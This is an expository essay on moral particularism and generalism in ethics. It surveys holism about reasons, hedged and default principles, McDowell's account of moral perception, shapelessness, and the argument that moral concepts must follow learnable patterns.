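Jonathan Bennett, Crisp, Hooker and Raz deny that the reason in the table varies. They count the conditions as part of the reason, so the whole reason is present only in the first row. Dancy answered that the conditions do not themselves count in favour of driving anyone anywhere.

Väyrynen uses plants to illustrate the distinction between a reason and its conditions. Water, light and nutrition make a plant grow, but only if there are no pests or frost. Few people would say that the absence of frost is part of what makes the plant grow. He also mentions theories on which people can have claims of justice to food only where there are institutions to distribute it. Without such institutions, letting people starve may be morally bad but not unjust. It seems more natural to treat the institutions as a condition for having a reason of justice than as part of what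 counts in favour of feeding someone.

These examples make Dancy's distinction plausible, but they do not make the subject harder to codify. A gardener who knows all the conditions can predict which plants will grow whether or not she counts the absence of frost as a cause.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related difficulty for McKeever and Ridge's *Principled Ethics* (2006). The book uses a version of utilitarianism, which McKeever and Ridge do not endorse, as an example of a theory that is both holistic and principled. On this theory, pleasure is a reason for an act if and only if it is not sadistic, and pain is always a reason against. An act is right if no alternative has a better balance of reason-giving pleasure over pain. The reviewer rewrites the first clause so that non-sadistic pleasure is always a reason for an act. The new theory is atomistic, but it agrees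 with the old one about which acts are right and even about which pleasures give reasons. The reviewer doubts that anyone convinced of one theory could find grounds for rejecting the other, and so doubts that the original is holistic in an interesting sense.

The same reviewer objects that a theory can count as holistic too easily. McKeever and Ridge say every reason needs an enabler, because nobody has a reason to do what she cannot do. By that standard, a utilitarian who thinks pleasure and pain always count would be a holist merely for accepting this limit on reasons. The reviewer suggests that holism should require a local enabler, one that some reasons need and others don't. Freedom from duress would qualify, since it affects whether a promise gives someone a reason to act but not whether another person's need for medical help does.

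The reviewer also proposes a stronger holism, in which there is no limit to the features that might be reasons or enablers. Nobody could then state a complete theory in either form. This stronger holism would imply particularism, but only because it adds the claim that McKeever and Ridge dispute.

Moving the conditions into the reason therefore does little by itself to help generalists. If three or four conditions are enough, the whole reason is short and a judge can learn it. If the conditions never run out, the whole reason might be as long as a description of the world, and no more useful as a principle than the endless generalizations that follow from supervenience. Atomism about whole reasons is compatible with either possibility.

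### A fixed core beneath the variation

Some generalists reply more modestly that many reasons vary but that these all depend on a few that do not. McNaughton and Piers Rawling look for the fixed reasons among basic duties like Ross's, and Crisp looks for them among the virtues. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy calls Crisp's position a model of how generalists should argue. A few constant reasons would not trouble Dancy, because morality might not need them. But if every other reason depended on them, that would explain why morality needs them.

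McKeever and Ridge are more skeptical of this division. If a man promises to buy someone a plaid cap, they think it odd to say that he has one reason to keep his promise and another to buy a plaid cap. The second would add no weight to the first, and they doubt that a reason without weight is a reason at all. The reviewer replies that the second reason could inherit its weight from the first, provided that nobody counts the weight twice. People may also notice the dependent reason first. For instance, they might object to an act because it is deceptive, when the undeserved pain it causes is what really counts against it. On this account, particularists are right that the reasons people ordinarily notice vary a great deal, but wrong to conclude that nothing constant underlies them.

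Words for virtues and vices raise a further problem. "Kind", "just" and "cruel" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe an act and evaluate it. McNaughton and Rawling, who are otherwise sympathetic to particularism, accept that the justice of an act always counts in its favour. Dancy rejects even this sort of principle. He offers the considerate act of wiping a torturer's brow as a counterexample, and suggests that a cruel response may sometimes be exactly what the situation calls for. Even if he is right about both, generalists could build a core from other virtues, as long as enough of them always count the same way.

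Rebecca Stangl has defended a view between these two. She holds that when an act is virtuous in some respect, that may not count in its favour and may even count against it, but when an act is vicious in some respect, that always counts against it. On her view, Dancy could be right about the torturer and wrong about cruelty. This fits the examples fairly well. Cases of misplaced consideration are easy to think of, but someone who defends a harsh reply will often say that it was not really cruel.

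That defence also has a drawback, because thick concepts take judgment to apply. If the dinner guest accepts that cruelty always counts against a joke, she still has to decide whether the joke about the stammer is cruel at the first dinner and at the party where the guest of honour has asked for it. If the difference between the two occasions determines whether "cruel" applies, the principle stays constant, but applying it requires much of the judgment that particularists emphasize. Two people who share the principle may disagree about both cases, and whether they judge correctly will depend largely on how well they recognize cruelty.

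### What it means to count in favour

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) argues that particularists hold two claims that together leave them unable to say what a reason is. Particularists usually assume that non-moral facts about an act, such as its breaking a promise, give rise to reasons of various strengths, and that those reasons together determine whether the act is right or wrong. The first claim, holism, concerns the step from the non-moral facts to the reasons. The second, which Berker calls noncombinatorialism, is that no finite formula takes one from the reasons to the verdict.

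He compares reasons to forces in Newton's physics. Each body pulls on another with a force that depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and these forces add up. If the pull between two bodies could instead shrink, vanish or reverse whenever other bodies moved, and no formula described how the separate pulls combined, it would be unclear what it meant to say that one body was pulling another in some direction. Nobody could use that claim to predict how the second body would move under any particular conditions.

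Berker considers what particularists could mean by a reason for an act. Ross defines a reason as a fact that would settle the matter if nothing else counted, but particularists cannot use this definition because it would not allow reasons to vary. They also cannot define a reason as a fact whose removal would make the act less right, because removing it may change the other reasons. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to do something for a friend, but doing it might be even better if the other person were not a friend.

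A more promising definition is that a reason for an act is a fact that contributes to making the act right. Berker tests this with formulas. Let r₁ and r₂ be the strengths of two reasons, with positive numbers for reasons in favour and negative numbers for reasons against, and let t be the total case for the act. On the simplest formula,

t = r₁ + r₂

a reason in favour always raises the total and a reason against always lowers it. The same is true if one cubes r₁ before adding, since the cube of a negative number is negative. But consider

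t = r₁² + r₂

If r₁ is −3, it adds 9 to the total, so a reason against the act strengthens the case for it. Multiplying the two reasons causes a different problem. When r₁ is 2, the total is 6 if r₂ is 3 but −6 if r₂ is −3, so the first reason no longer simply counts in favour.

Berker calls a formula quasi-additive if every reason makes a discernible difference to the total and always moves it in its own direction. He argues that reasons can contribute to rightness only if the true formula is quasi-additive, and most possible formulas are not. Particularists say that nobody can write the formula down, so Berker asks how they could know that it is quasi-additive. If they answer that this follows from the meaning of the word "reason", he asks why that meaning should not constrain the formula further, perhaps enough to make it finite.

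Dancy distinguishes a fact's favouring an act from its making the act right. A person can think "There is this reason for jumping; so I'll jump" without first concluding that jumping is right. Berker replies that a similar problem remains. The person's reasons must still combine to make jumping, rather than staying put, the correct thing to do, and particularists will presumably deny that any finite formula describes how those reasons combine.

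This argument is less of a problem for Ross, although he too denied that there are general rules for weighing his duties. His reasons never switch between counting for and against an act, so he can keep his definition. Particularists could avoid the problem by accepting a finite formula, but they would then have to join the kind of theoretical debate they distrust, for instance about whether the right act must have the most reason in its favour or only enough. They could also stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong, but they would then lose the argument from holism, which is about individual reasons.

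Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, thinks particularists need neither escape. Suppose that in some situations we add up the reasons for and against an act, while in others we double the strength of every reason against it before adding. Either way, each reason can move the total in its own direction. But there may be no finite way to say which situations call for doubling, in which case no one could write down the complete formula.

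Berker had anticipated a patchwork of this kind and objected that it can make a reason for an act count against it. His example is a formula that adds r₁ and r₂ as usual but subtracts 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10, so a reason of strength 10 in favour of the act lowers the total by 490. Lechler replies that only some patchworks have this problem, and that the one that doubles reasons against the act need not.

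She also denies that particularists must know that the whole formula is quasi-additive. It may be enough that nothing in their view rules this out. They can also cite the cases they have considered so far, if each reason in those cases moved the total in its own direction. The first point is a good defence against the charge of incoherence. The second is a little awkward for particularists, who warn against assuming that a feature will behave in new cases as it did in old ones, although Dancy allows past cases to suggest what to expect.

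A harder problem for Lechler is that Dancy seems to reject quasi-additivity outright. Dancy compares reasons to rats that may turn on each other even when they are supposed to be on the same side, and recalls the joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. If one has to finish the meal, small portions make it better. Lechler points out that small portions are then no reason against going to the restaurant, so the joke does not illustrate a reason against going that weakens the overall case for staying away.

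She offers a better example. Some friends are choosing between a bar with live music and a bar without it. They like live music, but they hear that the band is bad, so they lean towards the quiet bar. Then they learn that the band plays folk music, which they do not much like. This is another reason to avoid the first bar, but they mind bad playing less in folk music, so on balance they are more willing to go there than before. Suppose that live music counts for 3 and the bad playing for −5, for a total of −2. The folk music counts for −1 but changes the bad playing from −5 to −2, so the total rises to 0.

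The folk music counts directly against the bar, and indirectly in its favour by weakening another reason against it. Lechler argues that only the direct contribution has to match the direction of the reason, and Dancy's remarks are compatible with that. Berker could agree, since his formula combines the reasons only after they have their final strengths. But Dancy pictures deliberation differently from Berker. He thinks people take in one fact at a time, and each new fact may change how much the earlier ones count, so they don't fix the strength of every reason before combining them.

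Lechler's defence shows that particularists can talk about reasons without contradicting themselves, but it gives them no grounds for thinking that the formula is impossible to write down. Holism does not either, because it concerns how facts come to be reasons, and a finite formula could still combine the resulting reasons.

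## Principles that allow exceptions

The rule about promises began with two exceptions and soon needed a third, for fraud. If such lists never end, nobody can state the whole rule. Several philosophers, some closer to particularism and some to generalism, think a principle like "lying is wrong" can still be true and useful.

Two cases challenge that principle. In one, a murderer at the door asks where his intended victim is hiding. In the other, people are playing Diplomacy, a board game that is no fun unless players lie to one another. Someone might say that dishonesty still counts against lying to the murderer, but that the victim's life outweighs it. This is harder to say about Diplomacy, where there seems to be nothing wrong with lying. So the game is a counterexample even to the contributory principle that lying always counts against an act.

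A principle can include exceptions and still be universal. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, points out that "killing counts against an act except in self-defence" applies to everyone everywhere, just as "killing counts against an act" does. But a principle with enough exceptions may apply to only one case, and so might not explain what different wrong acts have in common.

### An empty hedge

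The easiest way to avoid listing exceptions is to say that lying is wrong unless something defeats its wrongness. Väyrynen warns in his 2011 survey that a hedge that means only "except when it is not" makes a principle trivial. Two judges who disagree about whether lying in a board game is wrong can both accept the principle. So can a judge who approves of every lie she hears, as long as she says each time that something defeated the wrongness. The same hedge would protect the claim that whistling is wrong from counterexamples just as well.

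A hedged principle against lying has a little more content if the person judging must name what defeats the wrongness. She then has to explain why she excuses a lie, though not why she condemns one. But she still learns nothing from the principle about which explanations are good.

### Lying is wrong, and that's it

Holton bases his principled particularism on the idea that moral principles have endless exceptions. He argues in Cullity and Holton that one can always imagine a further feature that would reverse a principle's verdict, and then another that would reverse the amended principle's verdict. He compares this to Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. Nobody takes that proof to show that arithmetic is arbitrary or that children cannot learn it.

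Holton still wants each true verdict to follow logically from a principle and the facts. The difficulty is that in deductive logic, adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. If "this is a lie" and "lies are wrong" together prove that an act is wrong, they still prove it after one learns about the murderer. Holton solves this by adding a clause, "that's it", to the argument. His own example is killing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to lying:

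1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie and that's it, you should not tell it.
3. That's it.
4. So you should not tell this lie.

The third premise means that, given the facts, no other true principle supersedes the one in the argument. A principle supersedes another if it covers a more specific kind of case and gives an incompatible verdict. When a murderer is at the door, one such principle might be "If a lie protects someone from murder, and that's it, you may tell it." The argument above is then still valid, but its third premise is false.

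This hedge has content, because people can dispute it. Those who reject a moral argument often say that it leaves out a relevant fact, which amounts to denying "that's it". Holton adds that utilitarians need a similar premise, because a list of the pleasures and pains an act would cause shows whether the act is right only if the list is complete.

Timothy Williamson raised a harder problem, using the absurd principle that if something is a lie and that's it, you should tell it. A counterexample would be a lie that you should not tell and for which "that's it" is true. But someone can always build a more specific principle by adding an irrelevant truth, such as "if something is a lie, grass is green and that's it, you should not tell it." This supersedes the absurd principle, so "that's it" is false and the lie is no longer a counterexample. The same method makes every moral principle true.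 Holton replies that a sentence padded with irrelevant conditions is not a moral principle, though he admits he has not worked out the details. The reply is reasonable, but it requires already knowing which facts are relevant to lying, which a judge might have hoped to learn from the principle.

Holton accepts that his principles justify verdicts without giving anyone a procedure for reaching them. A systematic judge could set out each verdict as an argument, so that others could see exactly what she had assumed. But she could not list the exceptions in advance, and she could never be certain that "that's it" was true. Holton sees the same pattern in law, where a court that departs from a precedent usually says that the new case has a further relevant feature and leaves the old rule in force for other cases.

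### Default rules

John Horty changes the logic instead. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), he treats reasons as the premises of default rules, which let a person draw a conclusion provisionally and withdraw it on learning more. Let L stand for "this is a lie", M for "it would mislead a murderer about where his victim is" and W for "telling it is wrong". A judge might have two defaults:

Default 1: L → W

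Default 2: L and M → not W

She ranks default 2 above default 1 because it is more specific. If she knows only L, only default 1 applies, and she concludes W. If she then learns M, both defaults apply and their conclusions conflict. Default 2 ranks higher, so it defeats default 1, and she replaces W with "not W". An extra premise has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in the deductive logic that Holton keeps.

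Horty also allows rules that exclude a default altogether. If the judge has a rule excluding default 1 during games of bluff, a lie in Diplomacy gives her no reason to condemn it. At the murderer's door, the lie did give her a reason, but a higher-ranking default defeated it. The logic can therefore represent both ways a lie might be permissible. Väyrynen cites Horty among those who argue that general principles can predict and explain how reasons, enablers and defeaters work together.

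Horty's judge is the most systematic in this section. She must have her exceptions and their ranking in advance, and her verdicts follow from them. If she lacks default 2, she will condemn the lie to the murderer, and nothing in her reasoning will alert her to the mistake. If she has both defaults but has not ranked them, the logic permits either conclusion. Holton could accept all this and still say that no finite set of defaults covers every case.

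### Pain and shoelaces

Horty's logic would work just as well with a default against brown shoelaces as with one against lying. Something else must explain why there should be a default against lying but not against brown shoelaces, and critics say that particularists cannot explain this.

One objection to particularism is that it flattens the moral landscape. Many particularists hold that any fact can be a reason in the right setting. If so, pain and shoelace colour seem to differ only in how often they matter, whereas most people would say that pain matters more deeply. Crisp objects that an extreme particularist cannot explain why causing serious harm matters so often and the fact that it is Tuesday never does. The objection does not threaten holism itself, because a holist can deny that shoelace colour is ever a reason.

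Dancy replies that some facts are default reasons, which "arrive switched on". If a lie counts against an act, nothing further needs explaining, but if it does not, as in the game Diplomacy, something must have switched the reason off. Shoelace colour needs an explanation only when it matters, for instance because a gang attacks people who wear red laces. On this account, pain and shoelace colour differ in kind, regardless of how often each matters.

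David Bakhurst, who is sympathetic to particularism, objects that Dancy has not said what makes a reason a default. Väyrynen argued in 2004 against the obvious answer, frequency, by imagining a Nasty World whose inhabitants are so coercive and deceitful that most promises result from manipulation and so normally give no reason to keep them. If defaults depended on frequency, a promise would be a default reason in our world but not in the Nasty World, merely because people there behave worse. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, adds that if "usually" means more than half the time, the default on lying would reverse when the share of lies that are wrong fell from 51% to 49%.

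In his doctoral thesis, Tuck examines eight ways in which particularists might answer the flattening objection, including default reasons, and rejects them all. He concludes that nobody could answer it, because that would require knowing the whole moral landscape, including a complete list of the facts that are central to it. He thinks this does no harm, because people only ever have to decide about the situation they are in, and they can do so by comparing the reasons they find there.

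This sets too high a standard for an answer. A person can know that pain matters more deeply than shoelace colour without a complete list of what matters, just as she can know that Everest is higher than the hill behind her house without a map of the world. Tuck is more convincing when he warns against treating any such list as closed. Nuclear weapons and man-made climate change introduced morally relevant facts that no earlier list could have included.

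A judge who accepts default reasons knows which considerations to look at first and when she owes an explanation. This makes her more systematic than a judge who starts afresh each time, but she still has to recognize in each case whether anything stops a default reason from counting.

### Privileged conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little try to explain such defaults. In papers from 2004 and 2007, they argue that lying is wrong in privileged conditions, and that these need not be the most common. They call such claims defeasible generalizations.

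Tuck explains Lance and Little's idea of privilege with football. Five-a-side football counts as football because it is a variation on the eleven-a-side game, with a smaller pitch and goals to suit the smaller teams. No one could understand it as five-a-side without some idea of the full game, even if most people played five-a-side. Lying in the board game Diplomacy is similarly a variation on ordinary conversation. The players can enjoy deceiving one another because they all know they would normally expect the truth. Lance and Little make a related point about evidence. In normal conditions, seeing a cup as red justifies believing that it is red, and one should hesitate only if the light is poor or one has been drinking.

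The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lance and Little's account covers more cases than Holton's clause. Holton lets a principle give way when another moral principle supersedes it, and Lance and Little also let it fail when the situation has removed its point. Their account suits the board game Diplomacy well, since it would be strained to say that players lie to fulfil a weightier duty.

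The appeal to privileged conditions suits the case of the murderer less well, because someone has to explain why his question falls outside those conditions. If the only answer is that lying to him is not wrong, then "lying is wrong in privileged conditions" means only "lying is wrong except when it is not", and the hedge is empty again. According to Thériault's *Particularism and Generalism Revisited* (2020), Dancy similarly objects that defeasible generalizations do not settle what exceptional cases are like or why they are exceptional, and so cannot guide people who face them. McKeever and Ridge add that Lance and Little avoid flattening the moral landscape only by adopting the language of generalists.

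On this view, a judge's skill consists in noticing when conditions are no longer privileged and understanding how they differ. She can apply "lying is wrong" almost mechanically in ordinary conversation, but she has no list of the ways a conversation can stop being ordinary.

### Why lying is wrong

In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen uses his idea that every moral reason has a basis, which explains why it counts, to hedge principles. A lie that lacks the basis of the reason not to lie is a permissible exception. The hedged principle is roughly that lying is wrong in all cases except the permissible exceptions.

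He illustrates this with two deliberately simple theories. On the first, a lie counts against an act because it helps to undermine useful practices such as trusting what people say. On the second, it counts against the act because the speaker owes the listener the truth. Lies told in the game Diplomacy can be excusable on both theories. On the first, they are harmless as long as people trust each other no less after the game. On the second, the players have given up their claim to the truth by agreeing to play. If a parent lies to a government death squad hunting for her activist daughter, her lie is also excusable on the second theory, since the squad has no right to know where the daughter is. On the first, it is excusable only if it does little damage to trust.

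The two theories disagree more sharply about lies that nobody will ever discover. Suppose a man falsely tells his dying father that he has made peace with his brother. If only trust matters, there may be no moral reason against this lie, but there is one if he owes his father the truth.

A judge who knows the basis can therefore work out exceptions that nobody has listed, even in kinds of case she has never met. This is an advantage over the empty hedge, but she loses it if she knows only that lying is wrong when it has whatever property makes lying wrong. She also needs judgment to apply the property, since people disagree about who is owed the truth. If her theory is wrong, her mistakes will follow a pattern. For example, a judge who wrongly believes that only trust matters will tend to excuse all undiscoverable lies, while a less systematic judge might condemn some of them.

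On Väyrynen's account, "lying is wrong" can be true even if most actual lies are exceptions. He compares it to "ravens are black", which albino ravens do not refute, since they are irrelevant to its truth. So a judge can know that such a principle is true without knowing how often it will mislead her.

Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton, gives another way to work out exceptions. He calls a fact a presumptive reason if it counts for or against an act unless something undermines it. In his view, we should not deceive people because we should respect their pursuit of their own ends. A murderer's ends deserve no such respect, so there is no reason not to lie to him. Cullity lists several norms, such as helping people in need, not forcing them and keeping promises. A reason is undermined when what it serves goes against another norm. For example, the pleasure of dominating someone goes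 against the norm against forcing people. The list of norms is therefore also a guide to their exceptions, and a judge could learn it. But Cullity does not claim that his list is complete, and lying in Diplomacy needs a different explanation from lying to the murderer, because there is nothing bad about wanting to win a game.

### Tigers have stripes

Ravi Thakral argues that ordinary moral principles are generics, general sentences like "tigers have stripes" that do not specify how many cases they cover. A tiger without stripes does not make the sentence false, and a generic's truth does not depend on any fixed proportion of cases fitting it. In examples that Tuck quotes from him, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks are infected, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are.

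Some generics allow far more exceptions than others, and Thakral thinks moral principles vary in this way too. "Pleasure is good" may have few exceptions, while "stealing is wrong" may have many. The principle against torturing babies for fun may have none, like the chess rule that bishops move diagonally.

Reading moral principles as generics fits the way people talk. Someone who says that lying is wrong does not usually take it back when a friend mentions Diplomacy, a board game in which players are expected to lie. But this reading offers little help to someone who wants to judge cases systematically. Nobody should infer from "ticks carry Lyme disease" that the tick on her arm is infected, and if "lying is wrong" is the same kind of sentence, she cannot infer from it alone that a particular lie is wrong. She also needs to know how strong the generic is and whether the case is typical,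 and the sentence specifies neither. Of the hedges considered here, this one is closest to the empty hedge in how little it guides judgments about cases, even if it best describes what people mean.

Tuck doubts that moral principles are enough like sentences about animals for the comparison to help. Believing that every tiger has stripes does little harm, but a man who never lies might betray a neighbour who is hiding Jews from the Nazis. This is a good reason to be careful with generics in ethics, but moral principles could still be generics, since people can express important claims in loose sentences.

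Psychologists have found that people tend to overgeneralize generics. For instance, they agree that all ducks lay eggs, when only females do. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, use this tendency to explain away the appeal of general moral principles. If people move from "lying is wrong" to "all lies are wrong" as easily as they overgeneralize about ducks, the fact that a universal principle seems obvious is poor evidence for it. They aim this argument at generalists who rely directly on such intuitions. It does not undermine the evidence of a generalist who accepts a principle because it explains her verdicts on many cases, including the murderer and the game.

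## Whether judging new cases well requires a pattern in the moral facts

Anyone who applies a hedged principle has to recognize exceptions, and experienced people often do so in situations that nobody taught them about. Particularists think this ability shows that good judgment does not depend on principles. Many generalists think it shows that the moral facts follow a pattern, because otherwise people could get new cases right only by luck.

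### Seeing what a situation calls for

The particularist account of this ability owes most to John McDowell. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) starts from a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs from instinct, the kind person acts because he recognizes what the situation requires. McDowell therefore treats kindness as a form of knowledge and compares it to a perceptual capacity. The kind person need not have the concept of kindness, as long as he sees the act as the thing to do.

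This capacity has to cover more than other people's feelings. Suppose a decision would upset one person, but another has a right to it. Someone who always spared people's feelings would decide wrongly, so a truly kind person must also be able to tell when a right matters more. Since considerations of any kind can turn up in the same situation, McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. He thinks the names of the virtues mark out different uses of a single sensitivity.

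McDowell also denies that virtuous people reach their verdicts by weighing reasons. If courage requires a woman to face a danger, she sees the danger as no reason at all to run away, rather than as a reason that stronger ones outweigh. In McDowell's term, the demands of courage have "silenced" that reason. He does allow that the size of the risk affects whether courage requires her to face it, but the claim that she then has no reason to run away still seems too strong. A firefighter who rightly enters a burning house and loses a hand has lost something she had reason to protect.

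McDowell's account of how people choose between concerns is more persuasive. A woman about to leave for a party learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. Either the party or her friend's trouble could move her to act, and which one stands out to her reflects her idea of how to live. McDowell thinks that nobody could rank such concerns in advance for every situation. However carefully people wrote down their moral outlook as rules, they would meet cases where applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because the rules may never have captured what they thought.

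Many people will recognize this experience, but a generalist can say it only shows that the rules were unfinished. The fact that good judges simply see the answer doesn't help particularists much either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a speaker may just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules. Robert Audi accepts a perceptual model of moral knowledge without being a particularist.

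The comparison with perception also has limits. People often know that breaking a confidence would be wrong before anyone has done it, and nobody can literally see an act that has not happened. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, warns that particularists who rely on the metaphor may end up with an atomistic empiricism, in which each moral perception stands alone. That would make it hard to explain how a verdict on one case could help correct a verdict on another.

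If the best judges succeed without consciously consulting principles, as the perceptual model suggests, generalists need to explain why principles should be central to ethics. Dancy goes further in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, calling principles at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and saying that using them might even lead people into error.

### Adding two

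If no principle guides the virtuous person, one may wonder what makes her verdicts consistent. McDowell thinks this worry rests on the prejudice that people can go on doing the same thing from case to case only if they are guided by a universal principle that someone could state. He attacks this prejudice with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

A pupil learns the instruction "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Even if he said along the way that he was adding 2 each time, he may have understood those words in the same odd way.

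We are rightly confident that an ordinary pupil will write 1,002. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on responses that human beings share, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, an idea he takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. People tend to imagine instead that a pupil who has understood the instruction has something like a mechanism in his mind that will keep producing the right numbers. McDowell objects that the pupil's behaviour so far is no better evidence for this mechanism than for the numbers the pupil will write next.

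If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity, moral judgment cannot be faulted for depending on one too. When two people disagree about a hard case and their arguments run out, one of them may be left saying "But don't you see?" McDowell rejects the view that either she knows a principle she has not yet put into words or there is nothing to see. She may be right about the case without having a principle, and she may still persuade the other person by describing the case more skilfully, although she cannot compel agreement as a proof would.

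McDowell applies the same idea to teaching. Adults tell a child what to do in a few cases and say a little about why, and the child goes on to judge new ones. It is remarkable that so little teaching is enough, but it would be at least as remarkable if the child had used those few cases to work out a universal formula that none of the adults could state. McDowell prefers to say that the teaching changes which similarities the child notices.

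This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a stated rule could make moral judgments consistent. It cannot show that morality has no such rule, because "add 2" is itself a rule that anyone can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Wittgenstein's example supports particularism, it seems to do so wherever people apply concepts. Kantians would have little to fear from that, because they could accept that the categorical imperative is no more secure than the basic rules of logic.

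McDowell does mention that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases of this kind, where disagreement resists argument. This could be because morality has no rule that anyone can state. But it could also be because the moral rule is complicated, or because people have more at stake in moral disputes and argue less honestly.

### What cruel acts have in common

In a 1981 paper, McDowell made a further suggestion, which Simon Blackburn called shapelessness. Suppose someone listed every cruel act and described each in wholly non-moral terms. McDowell thought there might be no way to say in those terms what all these acts, and no others, have in common. If so, nobody could learn to extend the list correctly without understanding the idea of cruelty.

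Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects examples meant to make this plausible. Margaret Little observes that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease a sensitive person or forget to invite someone to a party, but that a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. It may be cruel not to share it with her, kind not to if the chocolate might rot her teeth, and kinder to share it after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could go on indefinitely.

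Väyrynen distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim. The weak version is that the meaning of "cruel" does not include any non-moral description of what cruel acts share. The strong version is that no such description exists, so even someone who knew exactly which acts are cruel could not find one by investigating them. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry, so its meaning did not include the formula H₂O, but the samples they called water were still H₂O. If only the weak version is true, cruelty could be like water, and moral inquiry might one day discover what cruel acts share.

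Generalists therefore need to worry mainly about the strong version, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. Supervenience is compatible with it but does not support it. The example of the pupil who adds 2 supports at most the weak version. Showing that the pattern is too complex for anyone to put into words would not establish the strong version either, because the strong version is that there is no pattern at all. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is Kirchin's, that for all we know, moral and other evaluative concepts are shapeless, and Väyrynen replies that for all we know, they are not.

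Debbie Roberts offers indirect support for shapelessness. She imagines an outsider who studies how people use an evaluative word but does not engage with the concerns behind it. She finds it implausible that he could learn to use the word as they do, and thinks shapelessness would explain why he could not. Väyrynen answers that such an outsider would also fail to learn many other words. It may be impossible to say what painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and biologists may be unable to define some anatomical structures in terms of the genes and cells that produce them. This shows at most that pain and these structures are not reducible to something else. McDowell might accept the parallel, since he thinks even arithmetic makes sense only from inside a practice, but then shapelessness would not be distinctive of ethics.

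Another comparison suggests how people might recognize new instances of a shapeless kind. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects, but physics gives no reason to group them together because purpose is not a concept in physics. People can still recognize a tin opener of a new design because they know what tin openers are for. So a kind that has no pattern in one vocabulary may have an obvious one in another.

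"Causing suffering without a good enough reason" covers most of Little's examples of cruelty, but deciding whether a reason is good enough takes moral judgment. A generalist who hopes to find a pattern in cruelty using only non-moral terms, such as intentions, needs and suffering, still has to replace "good enough".

### More cases than anyone can learn

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in non-moral terms, because otherwise nobody could learn to use moral words. They begin with how verdicts change as people learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first verdict.

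Someone who understands the word "wrong" can judge whether an act is wrong from a non-moral description of it, even when the description is new to her. But she learned the word from a finite number of examples. If wrong acts had nothing in common that she could pick up from those examples, she would have no basis for applying the word to a new act.

A simple calculation shows the force of the argument. Suppose that everything relevant to whether an act is wrong comes down to 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it breaks a promise, whether anyone dies and whether the people affected agreed to it. The number of possible combinations is

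2²⁰ = 1,048,576

A child who heard verdicts on ten new combinations every day for ten years would learn the verdicts on roughly 36,500 combinations, or 3.5% of the total. More than a million would remain, and the verdicts she had learned would be logically compatible with every way of dividing the rest into right and wrong. If the remaining verdicts were as random as coin tosses, she could expect to get only half right.

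A pattern would make her task much easier. For example, whether a promise counts in favour of keeping it might depend only on whether there was duress, whether there was fraud and whether the promised act would be wrong. The other 17 features would then make no difference to this question, and every promise would fall into one of eight kinds.

McDowell can reply that cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, and that teaching makes people sensitive to it. This is plausible as a description of what learning is like. But given supervenience, this sensitivity must somehow respond to non-moral facts, and one can still ask what it responds to. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out that when people argue about controversial issues, they constantly claim that one case is like another, and usually cite non-moral similarities.

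In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu criticizes the part of the argument that relies on supervenience and concludes that particularism remains viable even if particularists are committed to shapelessness.

The argument does seem to establish that there is some pattern, at least if people judge new cases better than chance. How much of a pattern it establishes depends on how well they judge. Suppose they get 95% of new cases right. They must be able to pick up on something about most cases, but the other 5% could follow no pattern at all. With 20 features, that would leave about 52,000 exceptions, and anyone who wanted a complete moral code would have to list them.

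The pattern also need not be a short rule. A judge might give each new case the same verdict as the most similar case she remembers. She will do well as long as similar cases usually deserve the same verdict, even if no one can say exactly what makes them similar.

It therefore matters whether a pattern exists, whether anyone can state it briefly, and whether the judge uses such a statement. In familiar abilities, some of these can be true without the others.

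| What someone does | Does a pattern exist? | Can people state it briefly? | Does the person use the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Keeps a bicycle upright | Yes | Roughly | Rarely |
| Recognizes a friend's face | Yes | No | No |
| Guesses coin tosses | No | No | No |

Jackson, Pettit and Smith give good grounds for thinking that moral judgment is unlike guessing coin tosses, but their argument does not rule out that it is like recognizing a face. If it is, McDowell's main claims could still be true, that morality cannot be codified and that good people do not need it to be.

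### The wise person's checklist

McKeever and Ridge try to show that good judgment requires principles that people can state. They argue first that ordinary moral knowledge requires hedged principles, and then that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in a wide range of new situations, requires unhedged ones.

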